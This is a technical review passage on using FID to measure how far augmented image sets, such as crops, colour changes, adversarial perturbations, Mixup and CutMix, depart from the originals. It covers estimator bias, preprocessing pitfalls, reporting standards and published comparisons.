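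The table shows the average errors they found with Inception features. The standard of comparison is an RTD estimate from 300,000 images per generator.

| Images | Ordinary FID | Straight-line correction | Second-order VALE | RTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.59 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 101.59 |
| 20,000 | 1.72 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 30,000 | 1.11 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| 50,000 | 0.63 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.08 |

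RTD fails at 10,000 images, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its sensitivity to the rough first estimate. They recommend RTD for 50,000 images and second-order VALE for 10,000. At 50,000, RTD also had the lowest error when they used straight-line estimates as the standard, so its lead does not come from being compared with its own estimates.

This result matters most when augmented images take a lot of computation to make, as with style transfer or generated pictures. VALE with 10,000 images gave about the same error as the straight-line correction with 50,000. By contrast, cropping or recolouring 50,000 images takes very little computation. A correction of about 0.6 matters only when FIDs are low or close together. The calculation takes two seconds or less. Some other measures need fewer images, but their values are not FIDs.

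These methods also assume that the reference distribution is known, which limits what they can correct. A disjoint half or a test set is only a sample, so its error remains if the team varies only the number of augmented images. Computing FID at several sample sizes, shrinking both sets together, and extrapolating to infinite sample size removes the leading term of the bias from both.

Extrapolation can overcorrect when the source images are the reference. Suppose the team applies no augmentation and compares subsets of $M$ training images with the full 50,000. The full set has an FID of 0 against itself, so the bias of a subset is about $K(1/M-1/50{,}000)$, and the fitted line reaches $-K/50{,}000$ at $1/M=0$. If the bias were as large as for Chen and colleagues' generators, the extrapolated FID would be about −0.6. The team can avoid this by drawing source images at random with replacement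 and augmenting each one afresh, which gives the independent samples the theory requires.

A corrected FID is not comparable with an ordinary published one. Chen and colleagues list a published FID of 1.73 and a corrected value of 1.13 for the generator VAR-d30. For the 64-pixel version of StyleGAN-XL, another generator, the published value is 1.51 and the corrected one is 1.94. The correction removes an upward bias, which should lower the value, so the two evaluations of StyleGAN-XL probably also differed in some other way.

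### Resizing and compression

Image processing can cause differences of that size. In *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation*, Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) shrank the same photographs of faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels with several software libraries and computed the FID between the results, which should have been close to 0. Compared with the bicubic method of PIL, a Python imaging library, PIL's bilinear method had an FID of 0.64, the bilinear methods in PyTorch and TensorFlow had about 4.35, and picking the nearest pixel had 7.43. PIL averages over a wider area the more it shrinks an image. The PyTorch and TensorFlow methods used a fixed width and skipped many pixels, which creates jagged edges and false patterns called aliasing.

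Processing both sets the same way prevents the largest errors. Parmar and colleagues measured an FID of 2.98 for StyleGAN2, a face generator, when they resized both sets with PIL's bicubic method, and 2.75 when they used PyTorch for both. The FID was 7.45 when they used PIL for the real photographs and PyTorch for the generated ones. A team can easily make this mistake by downloading someone else's reference statistics and processing its own images with different software.

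CIFAR-10 images have to be enlarged for the Inception network, so the figures from Parmar and colleagues, who concentrated on shrinking, do not carry over. The interpolation method still matters, because enlargement turns 1,024 pixels into 89,401, or about 87 for each original pixel, and creates all the fine texture that the network receives. Nearest-neighbour enlargement makes each original pixel a block with hard edges, while bilinear interpolation blends it smoothly into its neighbours. Faint pixel noise therefore becomes a mosaic under the first method and soft blotches under the second. The choice may affect the FID of adversarial noise more than that of a colour change, even if the team treats both sets alike. Repeating the comparison with another interpolation method would show whether the ranking stays the same.

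Compression can have a larger effect than resizing. When Parmar and colleagues saved 256-pixel face photographs as JPEGs at PIL's default quality of 75, the FID against lossless copies was about 21, although the pictures looked the same. The effect was stronger at 256 pixels than at 512, which suggests it may be stronger still at 32. Rounding pixel values to 8-bit integers, by contrast, changed the FID by less than 0.01.

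If the team saved its augmented images as JPEGs but read the originals from lossless files, the compression could contribute more to the FID than the augmentation. Compression can also lower the FID when the reference images are JPEGs. When Parmar and colleagues compressed the output of a generator trained on JPEGs of churches, its FID fell from 4.00 to 3.48. They recommend storing images in lossless PNG format.

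The team can find most of these faults with one test. It sets the augmentation strength to zero, runs the originals through the whole process, including saving and reloading, and compares the result with the same originals as processed for the reference. The FID should be 0 apart from rounding.

### The baseline FID and the interval

The baseline FID is the FID between two disjoint samples of original images. It is useful only if it is computed with the same software and sample sizes as the augmented FIDs. Published baselines are a poor substitute because they vary. For CIFAR-10, Bińkowski and colleagues found 8.1, while *Enhancing variational generation through self-decomposition* (2022) reports 5.3 for a random mix of training images, including flipped copies, against the test set. With samples of 25,000 real images, Bińkowski and colleagues found 2.49 for photographs of bedrooms and 2.25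 for CelebA. The true distance is probably close to 0 in all these cases.

With the disjoint-half design, the team can split the originals at random, perhaps 20 times, and compute the baseline and all four augmented FIDs for each split. Subtracting the baseline removes most of the bias if the augmentation leaves the spread of the features roughly unchanged, but the team should report both the baseline and augmented FIDs in case it does not. If the baseline is often as high as the augmented FID, the sample is too small to distinguish the augmentation from no change. When Berthet and colleagues applied this criterion to real ImageNet pictures and generated ones, FID needed more than 10,000 images to separate them.

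When the reference is the source images themselves, making no change gives an FID of 0. The baseline, which is the FID between the source images and a fresh sample of photographs, then serves as a yardstick for the size of a change. If the baseline is 2, an augmentation with an FID of 1 has changed the measured statistics less than replacing the photographs with a fresh sample would.

Repeated draws usually give a narrow interval. Chong and Forsyth evaluated five generators 50 times each, with 50,000 images per evaluation, and found standard deviations between 0.04 and 0.06. This interval reflects the randomness of the draws but not the bias, so the baseline is still needed. Resampling a fixed set of images with replacement is a poor way to estimate the interval, because the duplicates add sampling error and raise the FID.

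### What a paper must report

*Training Denoising Models of Any Architecture Without Stored Images* (2026) documents its reference statistics well. It gives the source for each evaluation, including two different sources for CIFAR-10, and the number of images wherever the researchers computed the statistics themselves. It reports the lowest FID of three runs, which is on average lower than the FID of a typical run and so is not comparable with another paper's mean.

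Readers can compare FIDs for augmented data across papers only if each paper states:

- the reference set, its split and its size, whether the augmented images come from the same photographs, and the source of any downloaded statistics
- the operations and their strengths, including $\alpha$ for Mixup, and the classifier and $\epsilon$ for adversarial perturbations
- the share of images that went through the augmentation, the number of draws per image and the total number of augmented images
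- the resolution at which the augmentation took place, the file format and the interpolation method
- the FID software and its version, the Inception weights and the feature layer
- whether the FID is the ordinary estimate or a corrected one, and the sample sizes behind any extrapolation
- the baseline FID from the same software and sample sizes
- the mean and standard deviation over repeated runs, and whether those runs repeated only the random draws or also the training of any network involved
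- the mean term and the covariance term separately

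## Cropping, colour changes and adversarial perturbation

Addepalli, Jain and Babu (2022) made an early comparison of augmentations by FID in *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training*. In adversarial training, a network learns to resist adversarial perturbations by training on images that contain them. Earlier researchers had found that policies like AutoAugment, which raise accuracy in ordinary training, did not help adversarial training. Addepalli and colleagues used FID to look for the reason.

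### Crops and AutoAugment on CIFAR-10

Addepalli and colleagues compared two augmented versions of CIFAR-10 with unaugmented images. The simple version uses the usual zero-padding, random crops and flips. The complex version applies AutoAugment before the same three steps. They computed FID between each augmented version and the unaugmented images, both before and after an adversarial attack on the two sets.

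They also compared pixels in two ways. The first is the mean squared difference between two images' colour histograms, which ignores where the colours appear. The second matches each 8-by-8 patch of one image with the most similar patch in the other image or its mirror image, then averages the squared differences.

| Distance to unaugmented images | Crop and flip | AutoAugment, crop and flip |
|---|---|---|
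| FID, natural images | 24.02 | 37.62 |
| FID, both sets attacked | 33.41 | 43.75 |
| Colour histograms | 133.60 ± 94.05 | 289.25 ± 405.11 |
| Patches | 43.68 ± 23.37 | 51.39 ± 24.23 |

The values after ± are standard deviations across the test images. AutoAugment produces larger distances from the originals in every row, more than doubling the histogram distance but raising the patch distance by only 18%. Its effect also varies widely between images, because the policy leaves about 22% of CIFAR-10 images unaltered and inverts the colours of some others.

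The FID of 37.62 includes the effects of the crops and flips and of AutoAugment's rotations, shears and translations, as well as its colour changes. Subtracting 24.02 does not isolate the effect of colour, because FIDs are not additive. *Wuerstchen* (2023), a paper on a text-to-image generator, reports in an appendix that mild changes to brightness and contrast alone had no significant effect on FID for photographs from COCO and CelebA-HQ. Mild colour changes may therefore rank very low, but that result does not extend to inverted colours.

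### Why cropping and flipping score 24

A picture of a dog still shows a dog after cropping or mirroring, so an FID of 24 seems high. The black padding is a likely cause. The usual four pixels of padding on each side allow 81 possible crops (nine positions in each direction), and all but the central one have a black strip along at least one edge. Padding covers about 13% of the average crop. Heusel and colleagues found that black rectangles raise FID. Flips probably contribute little, because CIFAR-10 contains objects facing both ways.

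A second measurement by Addepalli and colleagues fits this explanation. They used cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, to compare the Inception features of each test image with those of its augmented version. With AutoAugment alone, a large share of images kept very similar features, but adding padding, crops and flips lowered the similarities. The team with four versions of CIFAR-10 could check the cause by computing one FID for flips alone and another for crops that fill the border with mirrored pixels instead of zeros.

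Part of the 24 may also be sampling error. Addepalli and colleagues give no baseline FID and do not state how many images they used for the FIDs. Their pixel distances and cosine similarities come from the 10,000 test images, so the FIDs may too. If they compared augmented images with the same images before augmentation, nearly all of the 24 would reflect the augmentation. If they used disjoint samples of 10,000, a baseline like the 8.1 that Bińkowski and colleagues found would account for about a third of it. The ranking of the two augmentations is more reliable than either FID, because the gap of 13.60 is large compared with the usual differences in bias.

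### What the attacked pairs can support

The second row of the table compares one attacked set with another, so it does not give the distance from clean to adversarial images. If an attack shifted the features of every image by the same large vector, both sets would move far from their clean versions, but the FID between them would not change.

The four FIDs barely constrain that missing distance. The square root of FID obeys the triangle inequality, so the direct distance between two sets is never greater than the total distance through other sets. For crop and flip, the root is 4.90 before the attack and 5.78 after it. The distances from the two clean sets to their attacked versions must therefore add up to at least 0.88, so at least one of them is 0.44 or more, which corresponds to an FID of only 0.19.

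Addepalli and colleagues used the attacked pairs for a different argument, which starts from a theorem about training on one distribution and testing on another:

$$e_t \le e_s + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(s,t) + \lambda .$$

Here $e_t$ is the error on the test distribution, $e_s$ is the error on the augmented training distribution, $d(s,t)$ is a divergence between the two, and $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single classifier of the chosen kind can reach on both. More varied training data can reduce the test error, but a larger divergence raises the bound. Addepalli and colleagues took the higher FID between attacked sets as a sign of a larger divergence, and inferred that AutoAugment cannot improve adversarial training unless the method compensates for the shift.

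The reported FIDs support this argument only weakly. The attack added 9.39 to the FID of crop and flip but only 6.13 to that of AutoAugment, so the gap between the two augmentations shrank from 13.60 to 10.34. If the attack made AutoAugment's shift especially harmful, one would expect the gap to grow. The argument therefore holds only if an FID of 37.62 is low enough for ordinary training to benefit and 43.75 is too high for adversarial training, but the experiment does not establish such a threshold. The divergence in the theorem also depends on how the classifiers under consideration disagree, which Inception features do not measure.

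The training results are also mixed. Addepalli and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 network, which is the share of test images it classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy was 50.00% with crop and flip and 48.11% with AutoAugment, as their explanation predicts, but 43.20% with no augmentation and hence no shift. Their explanation is consistent with this last result because it also treats variety as a benefit, but the distance alone cannot predict it.

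*AROID* (2023), which proposes a way to learn augmentation policies during adversarial training, reports the opposite order. On CIFAR-10, the larger network, WideResNet-34-10, reached 54.60% robust accuracy with AutoAugment and 52.26% with crop and flip. Addepalli and colleagues had found 53.99% with AutoAugment and 55.58% with crop and flip for the same architecture. Overfitting may explain the difference. In *AROID*'s experiments, the crop-and-flip network lost 5.6 points of robust accuracy between its best checkpoint and the end of training, while the AutoAugment network lost 0.5 points. Addepalli and colleagues' training method had almost no such loss, so AutoAugment had less overfitting to prevent. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) likewise found that AutoAugment and similar policies helped little when training included a million generated images,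 and suggests that their value depends on the implementation.

FID also predicted robust accuracy poorly in a larger test. *Robust Learning Meets Generative Models* (2021) describes adversarial training on a million images from each of seven generators, followed by tests on real CIFAR-10 images. A generator with an FID of 4.61 led to a robust accuracy of 32.4%, while one with a much worse FID of 12.96 led to 43.5%. A measure based on how well a classifier can tell real from generated images under attack ranked all seven generators correctly by robust accuracy.

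Another experiment by Addepalli and colleagues, which doesn't involve FID, gives better evidence that a mismatch between augmentations matters. They trained a ResNet-18 on one cropped copy and three AutoAugment copies of each image. Robust accuracy was 43.57% when all copies shared batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal values, and 51.81% when cropped and AutoAugment copies had separate ones. The training images were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how the network handled the mismatch.

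### From clean images to adversarial ones

In *On the Robustness of Quality Measures for GANs*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2022) compared adversarial images with the clean images they were made from. For each image, they searched for the perturbation that moved its Inception features as far as possible, using 100 gradient steps and a strict limit on the change to any pixel. Papers on new attacks more often measure the distance from adversarial images to a large reference collection. *Diffusion Models for Imperceptible and Transferable Adversarial Attack* (2023), which introduces DiffAttack, compares 1,000 images with the ImageNet validation set. *IDATA* (2026) gives the same value for clean images and adds two attacks that alter colours, ReColorAdv and cAdv.

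| Attack and images | Network attacked | Largest pixel change, out of 255 | FID without attack | FID with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attack, CIFAR-10 | Inception | 1.3 | 0 | 142.45 |
| Feature attack, CIFAR-10 | Inception | 2.6 | 0 | 473.19 |
| Feature attack, ImageNet | Inception | 1.3 | 0 | 3,013 |
| Feature attack, ImageNet | Inception | 2.6 | 0 | 7,929 |
| Five pixel-limited label attacks, 1,000 images | Six classifiers in turn | 16 | 57.8 | 62.8 to 101.8 |
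| PerC-AL, 1,000 images | Six classifiers in turn | No fixed limit | 57.8 | 57.7 to 58.4 |
| ReColorAdv and cAdv, 1,000 images | Four classifiers in turn | No fixed limit | 57.8 | 62.2 to 70.0 |

The clean value of 57.8 reflects the small sample size. Subtracting it from an adversarial value does not give the FID between clean and adversarial images. For the highest value, 101.8, the triangle inequality guarantees only that this FID is at least 6.2.

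The table still shows no simple link between FID and the strength of an attack. All five pixel-limited attacks changed pixels by up to 16 levels, yet their FIDs ranged from 5 to 44 points above the clean value. PerC-AL, which is designed to make changes that people cannot see, cut the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 92.7% to 6.5% but had an FID of 58.2, almost the same as that of clean images. An attack can therefore cause a classifier to mislabel nearly every image in a set without a noticeable rise in FID.

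A cleaner design would include a baseline, as *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023) does for images with artificial raindrops that mislead a classifier. It splits a dataset of real raindrop photographs into two halves and makes adversarial raindrop images from the clean counterparts of one half. It then computes the FID between these images and the other half, and divides it by the FID between the two real halves. The ratios were very close to 1, so the adversarial raindrops resembled real ones by this measure. The ratio does not show whether the images resembled clean photographs. In small samples, the same sampling bias in both FIDs also pulls the ratio towards 1.

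### Why faint noise can move features so far

An adversarial perturbation can change a feature much more than random noise of the same size. Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, and the weights all have the same size $a$ but different signs. If random noise changes each value by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, most of the effects cancel, and the feature typically changes by about $\epsilon a\sqrt{3072}$, or $55\,\epsilon a$. An attacker who knows the weights can match the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, so all the effects add up and the feature changes by $3{,}072\,\epsilon a$, about 55 times as much.

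In a real network, the gradient takes the place of the weights. The advantage over random noise grows with the number of pixels, and in this example it would be 388-fold for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. This is probably one reason Alfarra and colleagues reached much higher FIDs on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. Because FID cannot exceed the average squared feature distance between images and their perturbed copies, the FID of 7,929 means that the images moved by a root-mean-square distance of at least 89 units in feature space.

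The same example shows why it matters which network is attacked. Suppose a second network's weights have the same size as the first's and agree with them in sign for 60% of the pixel values. The perturbation changes the second network's feature by $(0.6-0.4)\times 3{,}072\,\epsilon a$, or about $614\,\epsilon a$. This is a fifth of the effect on the first network but 11 times the effect of random noise. If half of the signs agree, the contributions cancel. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) examines how this similarity between gradients affects whether an attack on one network also works on another, and how augmentation during training changes the similarity.

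*Latent Magic* (2023) argues that FID is unsuitable for adversarial examples, especially when the attacked network is Inception itself, because the attack distorts the features FID relies on. Alfarra and colleagues' FID values support this for attacks aimed at the features, but attacks aimed at the predicted label behave differently. In the DiffAttack paper, which compares attacks on six networks, attacking Inception-v3 did not give the highest FID with any of the five pixel-limited methods. With DI-FGSM, one of these methods, attacking Inception-v3 cut its accuracy from 80.5% to 0.2% and gave an FID of 67.1. Attacking ResNet-50 instead left Inception-v3 with an accuracy of 34.5% but gave an FID of 85.3. A label attack only needs to push an image across a class boundary, which may not require a large move in feature space.

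Adversarial perturbation can also make the features of different images more alike. *AugMax* (2021) plots the features an ordinary classifier produces for CIFAR-10 images from three classes. A many-step attack collapsed them into a small region around the class borders, while AugMix, which blends several altered versions of a picture, spread each class over a wider region. The covariance term of FID is positive in both cases, so it cannot distinguish a loss of variety from a gain. Comparing the total variances, $\operatorname{Tr}(S_1)$ and $\operatorname{Tr}(S_2)$, would show the difference.

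### A robust feature network

Alfarra and colleagues also showed that FID can be misleadingly low. They started from random noise and adjusted each image until its Inception features nearly matched those of a real photograph. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 9.94 for CIFAR-10 and 1.05 for ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 value is well below the 24.02 that Addepalli and colleagues found for ordinary crops and flips.

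R-FID, a proposed remedy, applies the FID formula to the features of an Inception network adversarially trained on ImageNet. Its two versions differ in the limit on perturbations during training. With the more robust version, an attack that changed ImageNet pixels by at most 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gave an R-FID of 4.5, compared with an FID of 7,929. Noise images optimised for a low R-FID still scored 340.

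R-FID has its own scale, so these values are easier to interpret when compared with its values for visible damage. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 gave an R-FID of 16.65, and noise of 0.4 gave 198.3. The attack limited to 0.01 therefore ranked below the mildest noise, as a viewer would expect. When Alfarra and colleagues raised the limit to 0.03, or about 8 levels out of 255, the R-FID rose to 264.6, higher than for the strongest noise. Adversarial training made the measure much harder to manipulate, but a large enough attack could still reverse the ranking.

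R-FID also keeps FID's dependence on means and covariances, which Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged as a limitation. Berthet and colleagues have since shown how to construct a small set of artificial feature vectors whose mean and covariance exactly match those of any target, so that the distance is 0. Their method works with features from any network, robust or not, but it doesn't produce images.

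*Deceptive Diffusion* (2024) trains a generator to produce adversarial digits. Because the images are too small for Inception, it uses 128 features from a digit classifier instead, and averages the Fréchet distance over the classes. *IDATA* still used ordinary FID in 2026 to judge how well an attack hides its changes.

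## Mixing two images

Mixing may change pictures visibly while producing only a low FID, whereas adversarial noise can produce a very high FID in pictures that look unchanged. An equal blend of a dog and a ship looks like neither, but if Inception's features responded linearly to pixels, a set of such blends would have the same feature mean as the originals and only a smaller spread.

### The linear case

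Let $\varphi(x)$ be the feature vector of image $x$, and suppose that blending two images blends their features in the same proportion:

$$\varphi\big(w x_i+(1-w)x_j\big)=w\,\varphi(x_i)+(1-w)\,\varphi(x_j).$$

The images $x_i$ and $x_j$ are independent draws from an original set with feature mean $m$ and covariance matrix $S$. The mixing weight $w$ (the $\lambda$ of Mixup) does not depend on either image.

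The average feature vector of the blends is $wm+(1-w)m=m$ for every value of $w$, so the mean term of FID is 0. Because the two draws are independent, their covariances add, and blends with weight $w$ have the covariance matrix $w^2S+(1-w)^2S$. If $w$ varies from blend to blend, the covariance of the whole set is the average of this expression:

$$S_{\text{mix}}=c\,S,\qquad c=\mathbb{E}\big[w^2+(1-w)^2\big].$$

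The square root of $S\cdot cS$ is $\sqrt{c}\,S$, which leaves

$$\mathrm{FID}=\operatorname{Tr}\big(S+cS-2\sqrt{c}\,S\big)=(1-\sqrt{c})^2\operatorname{Tr}(S).$$

The factor $c$ lies between 1/2 and 1, so blending pulls the features towards their mean. When the blending weights are drawn from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution, $c$ equals $(\alpha+1)/(2\alpha+1)$.

| Mixing weight | $c$ | FID as a share of total variance | Blends with at least 90% of one image |
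|---|---|---|---|
| Beta, $\alpha=0.1$ | 0.917 | 0.002 | 81% |
| Beta, $\alpha=0.2$ | 0.857 | 0.006 | 67% |
| Beta, $\alpha=0.4$ | 0.778 | 0.014 | 48% |
| Uniform ($\alpha=1$) | 0.667 | 0.034 | 20% |
| Always 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.086 | 0% |

Mixing with uniform weights gives an FID more than 18 times as high as mixing with $\alpha=0.1$, mainly because most blends at $\alpha=0.1$ are almost copies of one photograph.

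To turn these shares into FIDs, the team needs the total variance $\operatorname{Tr}(S)$, which it can compute from the original set's covariance matrix. The baseline of 8.1 for samples of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images gives a rough estimate. If all of it is sampling bias and the 2,048 features are uncorrelated with equal variances, the total variance is about 79. Unequal variances produce less bias for the same total, so the true figure is probably higher. With a total of 79, the linear FID would be about 2.7 for uniform weights and 6.8 for equal blends. Uniform Mixup would need a total variance of about 700 to match the 24.02 that Addepalli and colleagues found for crops and flips.

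The result also depends on how the photographs are paired. If both always come from the same class, blending preserves the differences between class averages and shrinks only the variation within classes, so the linear FID is lower than when pairs can mix classes.

Unlike Mixup, CutMix takes each pixel entirely from one photograph or the other. With linear features, the mean again stays the same. Every pixel also keeps its variance, and only the covariances between pixels on opposite sides of the seam disappear. The effect on the features depends on how similar the parts of a photograph are. Inception's last pooling layer averages an 8-by-8 grid of local responses. Suppose that each response depends on only one of the two photographs. If all responses within a photograph were identical, the average would behave like a Mixup blend, and the covariance would shrink by the same factor $c$. If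 they were unrelated, the average of 64 responses from two photographs would vary as much as the average of 64 from one, and the covariance would not shrink. Real photographs probably lie in between, which would give CutMix a lower FID than Mixup for the same mixing weights.

### How Inception departs from the linear case

Inception is not linear, so measured FIDs will differ from these values, and for Mixup they will probably be higher. Blending two unrelated photographs lowers the contrast and overlays two sets of faint outlines. This happens in nearly every image in the set, so the effects on the features need not cancel out when averaged, which would shift the mean.

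Each of Inception's units outputs 0 for a negative input and passes on a positive input unchanged, so its output for a blend can never exceed the blend of its two outputs and is often lower. If the input follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the average output is 0.40. Equal blending reduces the input's standard deviation to 0.71 and the average output to 0.28. For a set of such units, the FID is 0.126 times the total variance instead of 0.086, and the mean term accounts for about a third of it. Later layers combine these outputs with positive and negative weights, so individual features can shift up or down, and either shift raises the mean term. The covariance term is harder to predict because the later layers could restore some of the lost spread.

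Medina, Honeine and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Dark Knowledge*, use Mixup images as out-of-distribution inputs for distillation, which trains a small network on a larger one's predictions. They measured how far four image classifiers depart from linearity on these images by comparing each classifier's prediction for a blend of two CIFAR-100 images with the weighted average of its predictions for the originals. For all four, the divergence was greatest at a weight of 0.5, with peaks between 3.10 and 4.68, and vanished as the weight approached 0 or 1. This is only indirect evidence about FID, because the step that converts scores into class probabilities is non-linear, so even a classifier with perfectly linear features would show some divergence.

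CutMix departs from the original data mainly because of the edges of its patches. Harris, Marcu and colleagues (2020), who propose irregularly shaped masks in *FMix*, suspect that CutMix still distorts the data somewhat because all its images contain a square edge. A straight horizontal or vertical seam in almost every image could shift any feature that responds to such edges and so again raise the mean term. On CIFAR-10, the size of this effect may depend on the interpolation method, as may the effect of adversarial noise.

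The team can check how well the linear case describes its own mixed sets. If it describes Mixup well, the mean term should be no larger than sampling error and the ratio $\operatorname{Tr}(S_2)/\operatorname{Tr}(S_1)$ should be close to $c$. A larger mean term shows that mixing has moved the average features, which cannot happen in the linear case.

### Published FID values

Papers rarely report the FID between an ordinary Mixup or CutMix set and its originals. For example, in *GeMix*, Carlesso, Patulea and colleagues (2025) describe Mixup images of lung scans as anatomically implausible and propose generated images instead. They judge realism by eye and compare the spread of the sets in a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of 100 feature vectors per method. They found more variety among the augmented scans than among the real ones, although mixing should reduce variety in the linear case. But t-SNE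 does not preserve distances, so the plot cannot establish which scans are more varied.

*DP-Mix* (Bao, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to the comparison the team needs. It reports the FID of Mixup-based training sets against the original training and test sets. However, its methods were designed for differentially private training, which limits the influence of any single photograph, so they could not blend two random training images. One method blends several altered copies of the same photograph, and the other adds pictures from a diffusion model to the images available for blending. Blending copies of one photograph averages out the differences between the copies but keeps most of the differences between photographs, so the first method's FID should be closer to that of the underlying crops and flips than to that of ordinary Mixup.

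Other published FIDs are for images made by generators that received mixed images as input. Chen, Zhang and Romero-Soriano (2025), in *Augmented Conditioning Is Enough For Effective Training Image Generation*, gave a diffusion model a class name and a real image as a guide, then compared the generated pictures with real evaluation images from 90 ImageNet classes. The FID was 20.2 with an unmixed guide, 24.1 with a Mixup of two images from the same class and 26.6 with a CutMix. When they mixed the guides' feature vectors instead of their pixels, the order reversed, with 22.9 for Mixup and 20.3 for CutMix. Most of each value is due to the generator, since the FID was already 20.2 with unmixed guides. The generator also makes a new picture, which may not reproduce the overlay or the seam, so these FIDs don't show how far the mixed guides are from real images.

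*How far can we go with ImageNet for Text-to-Image generation?* (2025) reports even lower FID values, from 6.13 to 6.81, for a generator whose training included CutMix images. These values measure how realistic the generator's pictures are. They would be far too low as estimates of the FID of the CutMix images themselves.

For scale, *Generative Data Augmentation Without External Data* (Kua and Song, 2026) reports FIDs of 37.5 for CIFAR-10 and 39.7 for CIFAR-100 when images altered with RandAugment, crops and flips are compared with the real training set. We can't tell from the linear case whether a Mixup set would have a higher or lower FID, because that depends on the non-linear part.

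### Mutual information between learned representations

Harris and colleagues measured the same displacement by how much a model trained on mixed images learns about the originals. They used variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a short random code and then reconstruct the image from it. They trained one VAE on CIFAR-10 and others on Mixup and CutMix versions of it. Their measure is the mutual information between the codes of the VAE trained on original images and those of a VAE trained on mixed images, or how much one code reduces uncertainty about the other.

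Mutual information is hard to compute directly, so Harris and colleagues calculated upper and lower estimates. For the upper estimate, they passed real test images through the VAE trained on mixed images and measured how much information its codes contained about the images. For the lower estimate, they first passed the same images through the original VAE and used its reconstructions as the input, since reconstruction can only lose information. The table gives averages and standard deviations over five trials.

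| Training images | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.40 ± 0.45 | 78.05 ± 0.53 |
| Mixup | 68.58 ± 1.12 | 70.38 ± 0.90 |
| CutMix | 79.46 ± 0.75 | 83.17 ± 0.72 |

The three ranges do not overlap. Harris and colleagues conclude that Mixup distorts what a model learns but CutMix does not. They attribute this to convolutional networks processing images in small regions, since most regions of a CutMix image come from a single photograph, while every region of a Mixup image combines two.

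This measure is not a distance, because CutMix scores higher than the original images and no set can be closer to the originals than the originals themselves. A VAE trained on more varied images can learn to keep more detail, which could explain the higher score. The estimates also use a standard Gaussian in place of the average distribution of the codes, so they are too high whenever the two differ. If that difference is larger for CutMix than for the original images, it could account for part of CutMix's lead.

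### The nearest-neighbour test

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) took 10,000 images from each of several augmented versions of CIFAR-10 in *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness*. For each image, they used LPIPS, a distance based on neural network features, to find the most similar other image among the training images, the test images and the augmented set itself. As a check, they did the same for real training images, whose nearest neighbours were split almost evenly between the training and test sets.

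| Source of the 10,000 images | Neighbour in training set | Neighbour in test set | Neighbour in same augmented set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 95.93% | 0.32% | 3.75% |
| Cutout | 94.15% | 0.22% | 5.63% |
| CutMix | 84.04% | 4.45% | 11.51% |
| Diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 | 21.79% | 20.16% | 58.05% |
| Photographs from a larger collection | 30.12% | 29.20% | 40.68% |

Mixup images stay closer to the training set than CutMix images by this test. Rebuffi and colleagues consider this a drawback because they want images that add something the training set lacks. They think an ideal augmentation would produce images equally likely to resemble training and test images. The result for Mixup must depend on $\alpha$, since they note elsewhere that Mixup images tend to be too close to the originals when $\alpha$ is small and far from the original distribution when it is large.

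### Why the measures can disagree

Mixup is the less faithful method by Harris and colleagues' measure, but its images are more likely to have a training image as their nearest neighbour. These results can both be right because the nearest-neighbour test identifies which set contains the closest image but doesn't measure how close that image is. If the team slightly faded every photograph in the training set, almost every faded copy would probably still have a training image as its nearest neighbour, but the set as a whole would have shifted, and its FID would be above 0. A fresh sample of real photographs would have about as many nearest neighbours in the test set as in the training set, and its FID would be 0 apart from sampling error.

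Mixup may resemble the faded set in this respect. A blend with 90% of one photograph is usually closer to that photograph than to any other, but it has lower contrast and a faint second image. These small changes recur across the set, so they can affect the FID and what a VAE learns. A CutMix image can differ more from both sources because a large patch replaces whole objects, but most of its small regions still look like ordinary photographs.

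Either method could have the lower FID. In the linear case it is CutMix, because its covariance shrinks less, but the seams could raise its mean term enough to reverse the order. A fair comparison uses the same distribution of mixing weights for both methods and, as the reference, a half of the original images that was not used for mixing.

### What FID misses about the labels

FID uses only the images, not their labels. If all the labels in CIFAR-10 were shuffled, the FID between the shuffled and original sets would be 0, although no classifier could learn anything useful from the shuffled set. This matters more for mixing than for cropping or recolouring, because mixing also changes the labels. A set of Mixup images has the same FID whether each blend is labelled with both classes in the right proportions or with the class of only one of its photographs.

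CutMix can also assign a label that does not fit the picture, because the label depends only on the patch's area, not on what the patch shows. *A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (2022) gives the example of a patch that is cut from a picture of a dog but contains no part of the dog. CutMix still labels the mixed image as partly dog.

A Mixup blend can happen to look like a real photograph of something else, a problem that Bao and colleagues call manifold intrusion. The blended label then contradicts the photograph's correct label. Such an image would tend to lower the FID because its features resemble those of real images, even though it gives the classifier a mislabeled example.

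The effect of the wrong labels is less clear. Harris and colleagues cite experiments by Liang and others in which mixing the labels at random, independently of the images, changed performance only mildly. That result concerns the proportions of the two labels, so it doesn't show that arbitrary wrong labels are harmless.

Unlike FID, measures based on a classifier's loss depend on the labels, so the two are hard to compare. He et al. trained a network on CIFAR-100 and found a wide gap between its loss on clean images and its loss on Mixup images. Part of any such gap comes from the blended labels. If the mixing weights are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, even a classifier that identified both photographs and their exact proportions would have an average loss of about 0.5 on Mixup images, while a perfect classifier would have a loss of 0 on clean images.

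## What Inception features and two moments leave out

The FID calculation discards information about the images in two steps. The Inception network reduces each image to 2,048 features, so a change that does not alter these features cannot affect FID. The Gaussian fit then reduces the features of the whole set to their first two moments, the mean and the covariance, so a change that preserves both cannot affect FID either. Using a different network can reduce only the first loss, and comparing the features differently can reduce only the second.

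### How close the features are to ImageNet classes

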